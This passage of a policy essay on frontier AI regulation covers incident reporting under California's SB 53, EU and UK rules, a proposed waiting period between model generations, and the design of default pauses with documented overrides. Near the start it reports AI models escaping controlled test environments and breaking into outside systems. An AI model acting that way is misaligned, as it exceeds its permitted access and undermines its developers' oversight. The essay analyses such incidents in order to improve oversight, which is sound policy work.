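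These accounts were public, but outsiders cannot check whether any of the companies also filed a report in California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027.

On the published facts, California's law probably did not require a report of any of these break-ins. No account mentions a death or injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the only remaining ground for a report is deception. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they fall outside the law's definition even though the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its models broke out of a controlled environment, but that does not necessarily mean they deceived the developer, and the law also requires evidence that catastrophic risk had materially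 increased. The company is the first to judge whether an event qualifies, and if it decides that the event does not, it has no report to file.

New York's and Illinois's deadlines did not yet apply. Both laws largely follow California's approach, so a shorter deadline would not have helped if the events did not count as incidents.

The EU's code comes closest to covering them. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, starting when they have good reason to suspect the model was involved. However, the Act's duties concern models placed on the European market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a break-in by an unreleased model during a test in California.

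OpenAI announced the escape of 20 September five days after it happened, which allows a rough comparison of the deadlines. If the rules had covered the escape and the announcement had counted as a report, OpenAI would have met California's deadline with ten days to spare, just met the code's, and missed the 72-hour deadline by two days. The companies deserve credit for disclosing these cases, but they did so voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could have stayed silent without clearly breaking California's law.

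The definition is a bigger problem than the deadline. California could fix much of it by adding a fifth event, in which a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its developer's control, whether or not it does any damage. That would have covered every break-in described here. It would also be easy to apply, because the owner of the system can usually confirm what happened.

Under SB 53, the owner can already report a critical safety incident, as can any member of the public. But the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the act. This protection matters most when managers have decided that an event does not qualify.

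Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative from Virginia, wanted to add AI containment language to a federal bill after the Hugging Face breach. California can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and New York's new office has a similar power, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

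### When the recipient cannot act

Notifying a regulator does not guarantee a response. JPMorgan's main regulator received reports of the bank's limit breaches in 2012 and did nothing. A regulator may fail to respond because it doesn't understand the notice, because no rule requires it to act, or because it lacks the power to.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review what developers send it, but does not let it order a developer to stop anything. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government after weighing trade secrets and security. The attorney general can sue for a fine if a company reports late or misleads the public, but not because the reported model is dangerous.

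Britain has the opposite problem. Its AI Security Institute can understand almost anything a developer might send, since it tests the most capable models itself. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. It depends on developers' cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, hearing about incidents, or getting its way in a disagreement with a company about safety.

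The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw it. A developer that ignores a formal request risks the 3% fine. These powers apply to the European market, so they could keep a model from customers in the EU but would not necessarily stop a training run in the US.

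A notice has some value even if its recipient does nothing. It creates a dated record of what the company knew, which the NRC lacked for its own decision on Davis-Besse. It makes a later denial risky, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also gives legislators evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this as the main purpose of SB 53, because the state needs to learn more first. Governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, and those that wait may leave people exposed.

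These benefits all arrive later, though. They would not help much with a model that could do serious harm this week.

### Proposals in Britain and California

The Commons committee's report, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no mandatory incident reporting, weak controls on training and internal use, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

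The first gap on the list is the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. A power to stop depends on having these, because without an agreed limit officials must argue each case from scratch against a company that knows far more about the model than they do. The committee also notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British power to stop would therefore mostly work by keeping models out of Britain.

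The government had already moved some way in this direction. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause the government added to a cybersecurity bill in October, which would let it inspect AI companies, require tests and sanction those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer anywhere in the world if, for example, a British energy company relied on the developer's model. Smith objects that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion and was added so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it.

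Smith also points to a drawback for the public, since Britain relies on foreign models to find and fix security flaws. Research by GovAI found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. This is a fair warning about powers that make companies hesitate to release models, but a much weaker argument against a duty to report break-ins, which would not delay releases.

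On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, and that developers should report incidents rapidly. He offered these as principles for an international discussion during Britain's presidency of the G20 (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He did not say who would intervene or what event would trigger the intervention.

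Singer and colleagues gave California its most detailed advice that month, and their proposals are more modest. They want the state to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, to build up independent testing, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call SB 53 a first step. They would let companies design their own safeguards and have public bodies verify the results, which can work only if those bodies employ people who understand the evidence. Such people are scarce and change jobs. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI.

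### Amodei's waiting period

In June 2026 Anthropic, which such powers would restrain, called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with fines tied to a company's global revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In November its chief executive went further, though he opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The law would also let the government block risky training and make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

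The waiting period is meant as a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. The effect depends on how long a model takes to build. If each model needs the help of the one before it, takes *B* days to build and must then wait *W* days before it can help with the next, the number of generations in a year is

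$$\frac{365}{B+W}.$$

The build times below are invented, to show the pattern.

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A 90-day wait cuts the pace of new model generations by a third when models take six months to build, and by three-quarters when they take one month. It therefore has the greatest effect when AI is speeding up research the most. Even if building took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. The real slowdown would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

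This design avoids several problems that have undermined other limits. The wait would apply without anyone having to prove that a model is dangerous, so a disputed safety test could not delay it. Companies would know its length beforehand and could plan for it. But the wait is useful only if someone examines the model in the meantime and can extend the wait if the results are bad, so the proposal also needs the evaluators and the power to block.

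If the law does not define "much stronger", a developer can introduce a series of slightly stronger models and never trigger the waiting period. A better rule would compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

### Regulatory capture and undefined triggers

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for instance by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. Amodei had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic had already faced this charge for supporting regulation.

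In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, both welcomed the September proposal. Their support doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because established companies would also agree on a rule that protected all of them from newcomers. The content of the rule is better evidence. Outside tests and resident evaluators are a heavier burden for a small company than for Anthropic, though a revenue threshold like California's would spare the smallest. A waiting period, by contrast, mainly restrains whoever has the strongest model. The risk of capture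 is greatest in details such as who defines "much stronger" and who pays the evaluators.

The problem of undefined triggers is most serious for the power to block training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. To defend a block in court, a government would need to show that the developer had done, or failed to do, something specified in the law, not just assert that AI will turn out well or badly.

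Smith fears that ministers with broad discretion will use it too freely, but officials may also rarely use it. The NRC's staff, for example, struggled to defend a shutdown date for Davis-Besse that no rule required. A legislature that wants officials to use a power to stop should specify the events that call for it. Two events from the summer of 2026 are candidates that outsiders could verify: a model's escape into someone else's systems, and a developer's declaration that a model has reached the highest level in its framework.

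## Escalation by default with a documented override

Officials or managers who can stop a developer's work also need a way to let it continue, because the trigger may be a false alarm. Under presumptive escalation, work pauses by default, but a named person can lift the pause by signing a recorded reason. Enforcement discretion for nuclear plants works in roughly this way. NASA's shuttle waivers did too, and they show that the arrangement can fail badly.

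### Why breaking the rule should be costly

The economist Susanne Lohmann worked out the theory in a 1992 model of central banking. A government knows it will be tempted to create inflation for a short-lived gain in jobs, so it hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker. Using that power hurts the government politically, so it does so only in a severe crisis, when a rigid rule would do the most damage. The rest of the time, the strict policy stands and the public can rely on it.

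With no penalty for overruling, the government would do it whenever it liked, which amounts to free discretion, while an infinite penalty would hold it to a rigid rule. A penalty in between can do better than either, because the government then overrules only in the most extreme shocks, when flexibility is most valuable, and does so rarely enough that people still expect the rule to hold.

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, shows how the size of the cost determines how often a government breaks a promise to keep its exchange rate fixed. Let *u* be a random shock to employment, *k* the government's constant temptation to devalue, and φ the devaluation that people already expect. Keeping the rate fixed causes a loss of α(φ + *k* + *u*)², and changing it causes a smaller loss of γ(φ + *k* + *u*)². If changing the rate also costs the government *c*, it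 will do so only when

$$(\alpha-\gamma)(\varphi+k+u)^2>c.$$

Suppose that α − γ is 0.5, *k* and φ are zero, and shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The government then breaks the rule in 32% of periods if the cost of doing so is 0.5, about 5% if it is 2, and 0.3% if it is 4.5. Temptation raises these figures. If *k* is 0.5 and the cost is 2, the government breaks the rule in about 7% of periods, even before people start to expect it.

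The penalty for an override has to fall on the decision-maker. Obstfeld points out that a penalty borne by society as a whole cannot produce the best rule, but that a pay cut that benefits the public budget might. Even then, the rule can fail if people doubt it. If they expect a devaluation, keeping the exchange rate fixed becomes more painful, so the government may devalue after a shock it would otherwise have withstood. An AI company faces the same problem if its security team expects an override.

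Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that breaking a commitment has consequences because an audience can punish it. Voters can remove a government, but few of them follow the technical reasons for missing a target. Specialists can judge those reasons and forgive a miss when the reason is good. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a monetary target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Each time it explained why to expert observers, and its reputation did not suffer. Requiring a written reason discourages unjustified overrides only if someone with the knowledge to judge the reason will read it.

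Lohmann's model also shows why counting overrides can be misleading. In its solution, the government never overrules the banker, because in extreme cases the banker gives way just enough to avoid it. An AI company could likewise record no overrides because its testers decide that a borderline score is not a breach, knowing that management would lift a pause.

### Clinical trials: an independent board and a numerical boundary

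A treatment in a medical trial could harm patients long before the final results are in. An independent data monitoring committee therefore examines the results at set points and compares them with a stopping boundary, a limit chosen in advance on how far the results for the two groups of patients may differ.

*Perioperative oxygen fraction* describes a trial that tested whether giving patients more oxygen around the time of abdominal surgery prevented wound infections. The trial's committee could advise stopping on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. It could advise stopping for harm if the high-oxygen group had more infections and *p* was below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 trials. To stop for benefit, *p* had to be below 0.001. For example, if 90 of 563 patients in two nearly equal groups had infections, the harm boundary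 would require about 57 infections in the high-oxygen group and 33 in the other, while the benefit boundary would require about 30 in the high-oxygen group and 60 in the other.

The committee met on 24 January 2008 with results for 563 patients, more than 90 of whom had infections, and advised the researchers to continue. The paper does not report that the results had crossed either boundary, so this was probably not an override. The committee still had to use its judgement, because it could also advise stopping if serious side effects outweighed the possible benefits, and there was no numerical limit for that decision. It saw the results under coded labels, which made it harder for members to favour the treatment they hoped would work.

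Other trials give the committee more discretion. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, which concerned stroke patients, the researchers wrote that they could not specify precisely what would count as proof beyond reasonable doubt. As a guide, they gave the committee a difference of at least three standard errors. For 100 uncommon events in two equal groups, that is a split of about 65 to 35. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, the committee for a trial of ventilator settings could also consider evidence from outside the trial. This is sensible, since another trial may have answered the question in the meantime. The researchers running the trial did not learn the interim results unless the committee found clear proof of harm, so they had little basis for lobbying the committee.

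Statisticians can also design a trial so that continuing past a stopping boundary does no damage. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, includes an example with a "non-binding" futility boundary. Crossing it signals that the treatment is unlikely to prove effective. The statisticians calculated the risk of a false positive without assuming that the trial would stop there, so continuing would not increase that risk. An AI developer should likewise have safeguards that still give some protection if someone lifts a pause.

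The committee usually only advises. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC* is the protocol for a trial of chemotherapy around surgery for bowel cancer that has spread within the abdomen. The trial was to end after the first interim analysis if fewer than half the patients in the experimental group had complete surgery, or if major complications were at least 20% more common in that group than in the control group. The advisory committee's members were independent of the sponsor, but the trial's own steering committee made the final decision and had to tell the ethics committee if it did not follow their advice.

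### Prescribing alerts: a typed reason that changes little

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can usually dismiss the alert and give a reason.

Doctors usually override medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, with average override rates from 46% to 96%. Where researchers checked the overrides against medical records and guidelines, they judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In several studies, some doctors chose "other" as their reason and typed no explanation.

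The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are being careless. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. Reviewers found 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

Many alerts should be dismissed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports on a hospital where about one in ten medication orders set off an alert. Researchers examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so this percentage is probably lower than average. Still, a doctor who sees about 13 irrelevant alerts for every relevant one will find it hard to take the next one seriously.

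But doctors also dismiss alerts that matter. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78%) about drugs that can harm the kidneys over three years. Researchers examined 289 of the overrides and judged 29% appropriate. If that sample was typical, more than half of all the alerts were overridden inappropriately. Forty prescribers, about 7% of those alerted, received almost half of the alerts and overrode about 90% of them. A hospital that reviewed overrides by prescriber could have identified these 40 people and asked for their reasons.

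These mistakes can hurt patients. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, and all five that looked at harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides. They suggest that alerts a doctor cannot dismiss might help if hospitals use them sparingly. They also recommend ranking alerts by potential harm and explaining why each one appeared.

### Unstable approaches: a default that pilots rarely follow

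An airliner coming in to land should be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land by a set height, such as 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. Otherwise the approach is unstable and the crew should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The captain may still decide to land if that is safer.

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of these cases. Out of 10,000 approaches, up to 400 would be unstable, and crews would land all but about 12 of them. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) reports that the problem has lasted for decades and puts the go-around rate at 3% to 5%.

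The rule still serves a purpose even though most of these landings end safely. The British Civil Aviation Authority estimates in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that continuing an unstable approach makes a mishap, such as a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. It warns that crews and airlines can mistake an uneventful landing for evidence that they had enough margin, much as NASA's managers did with foam loss.

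Blajev and Curtis used a survey of 2,340 pilots to find out why crews continue. Among pilots who described going around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who described continuing. Fewer than half of the pilots who continued expected a reprimand. Many also considered the criteria unrealistic. On average, pilots thought an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but they thought they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet.

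The pilots have a point. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that some industry guidelines may call for go-arounds when the risk is very low, and they propose new ones. Go-arounds can be dangerous too, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in about one in ten. An AI developer that pauses a training run can usually save the model and restart it later, so pausing is a much safer default than a go-around, though it may be far more expensive.

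Managers had done little about the problem. Of the 880 people who visited a separate survey for airline managers, only 164 completed it, which Blajev and Curtis took as a sign of disengagement. They recommend that airlines set compliance targets and follow up every unstable approach that ends in a landing, without punishing the crew. They also think automatic cockpit warnings could be the most effective single measure.

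The Civil Aviation Authority wants to narrow the grounds for continuing the approach. The captain keeps the final authority, but should be able to point to a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft, that makes going around riskier on that occasion. Schedule pressure and unease about the manoeuvre do not count. Busy airspace is not normally enough either, because air traffic controllers plan for go-arounds. This is a useful model for AI companies because it leaves room for judgement while ruling out the reasons people under pressure are most likely to give.

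### What separates a working override from a formality

| | Trial boundaries | Prescribing alerts | Unstable approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the alarm is right | Chance alone rarely sets it off | From nearly always to almost never, depending on the alert | Most landings are safe, but a mishap is 80 to 100 times more likely |
| Who decides | The trial's leaders, on the advice of an independent committee | The doctor who wants to prescribe the drug | The captain who is trying to land |
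| Who learns of an override | The ethics committee, in the bowel cancer trial | Anyone who checks the records | The airline, if it checks its flight data |

People learn to dismiss an alarm that is usually wrong, and may then dismiss valid alarms too. That could explain why doctors in the study by Nanji and colleagues overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although the kidney alerts deserved far more attention. An AI developer should therefore fix or remove a test that repeatedly raises false alarms, rather than rely on overrides to handle them.

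Accuracy isn't enough if the person deciding also bears the burden of stopping. A captain who goes around faces a delay, extra fuel use and a difficult manoeuvre, all to avoid an accident that probably would not have happened. A trial's monitoring committee loses nothing if the trial ends early. Pilots have only seconds to decide, so they cannot consult an independent committee, but an AI developer can, because a paused model will still be there in a week.

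Review gives the decider a reason to take the record seriously. The reviewer needs to check whether each override was justified as well as count them, because a 78% override rate can reflect good or bad judgement. Review doesn't have to involve punishment. Having to explain a decision to a well-informed colleague is already a deterrent, and people are more likely to record overrides honestly when the consequences are modest.

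### An illustrative rule for one AI indicator

The rule below is an invented example. It uses a private test of 100 hacking tasks and assumes that a model that can solve 60 of them needs security level 3, as in Campos and colleagues' fictional Cybench limit.

| Part of the rule | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Breach | A model in training solves at least 60 tasks while the developer's security is below level 3. A missed or invalid test also counts. Outside testers run the test and declare the result. |
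| Default pause | Training and internal use of the model stop within four hours. Safety tests and security work may continue. The pause lasts until security reaches level 3 or an override takes effect. |
| Who may override | Only the safety director, who reports to the board's risk committee and whose pay does not depend on launches. If the director is absent or undecided, the pause continues. |
| Evidence needed | A different test, which catches at least 95% of true crossings with a false-alarm rate of 5%, shows no breach; or outside testers confirm that another safeguard protects the model equally well; or the pause itself would create a specific, greater danger. |
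| Reasons that do not count | Cost, launch dates, competitors' progress, and the fact that earlier overrides caused no harm. |
| Expiry | The override lapses after 14 days and the pause resumes automatically. |
| Renewal | The board's risk committee may renew it once, on new evidence and with the outside testers' written agreement. Any further renewal needs the regulator's consent. |
| Notice | The board and the regulator learn of the breach within 24 hours, and receive the signed reason before an override takes effect. |
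| Review | An outside reviewer judges every override within 30 days. The developer publishes yearly totals of breaches, overrides and overrides judged unjustified. |
| Changes | During a breach, the developer may tighten the limit or the test but not loosen either. |

*Optimal fiscal limits with overrides* (Coate and Milton, 2019) describes a parallel to the requirement for the regulator's consent. In its model, a politician who prefers higher taxes may exceed a legal limit only if the citizen who pays the taxes agrees. The public cannot approve each override of an AI limit, so a regulator has to act on its behalf.

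Suppose a model solves 64 tasks on day 1 while security is at level 2. Training stops that afternoon, and the board and the regulator hear about it by the next morning. The head of product asks for an override because the launch is five weeks away. The safety director records the request and refuses it because a launch date is not an allowed reason.

On day 3, engineers discover that some of the test's answers leaked into the training data. This makes a false alarm more likely, but it doesn't show that the model is below the limit, so the outside testers write 100 new tasks of a different kind. On day 9 the model solves 44 of them, well under the new test's limit, which is also 60. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a clean result from a second test this accurate was just enough to justify resuming. The safety director signs the override on day 10, and training resumes.

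Before the override lapses on day 24, the developer asks for a renewal and the outside testers repeat the new test. After two more weeks of training, the model solves 63 tasks. Leaked answers can't explain this result, so the committee has no grounds to renew the override, and the pause returns. The security team has kept working and reaches level 3 on day 52.

Training therefore stopped for 37 days in total, rather than the 51 it would have without the override. The developer gained two weeks, but the model crossed the limit at some point while security was still too weak. A shorter expiry would reduce that danger but require more frequent testing. If the director had signed a permanent waiver on day 10, the real breach might have gone unnoticed.

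### Partial versions at AI companies and the objections

AI companies have published parts of such a rule. The closest match is OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts, but it covers individual activities, not the decision to continue developing a model. OpenAI's clause on rivals and METR's condition for escape clauses both require a developer to disclose that it is making an exception. Neither requires the exception to have an expiry date or an independent person to approve it.

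One objection to escalation by default is that it puts pressure on testing, as Karnofsky described at Anthropic. An override relieves some of that pressure because a breach no longer has to mean a long stop. Having outsiders run the test also helps, but only if the developer cannot easily replace them after an unwelcome result, so the board's risk committee or the regulator should appoint them.

The safety director could also become too cautious or too compliant. A director who expects to lose the job over one mistaken override will refuse even well-supported requests, making the rule almost as rigid as one without exceptions. If executives can wear the director down, the director will approve overrides too often. The developer can have the outside reviewer examine refusals as well as overrides to detect both problems, and should adjust the personal consequences for the director if either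 kind of mistake becomes common.

Competition is the hardest objection to answer. Under the illustrative rule, competitors' progress is not an accepted reason to continue, so the rule does not address Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. A company writing its own rule would probably add that reason, and could then use it to justify continuing after almost any breach, since a competitor is nearly always close behind. If the rule includes this exception, the regulator should decide when it applies because the regulator, unlike the company, can ask competitors what they are doing.
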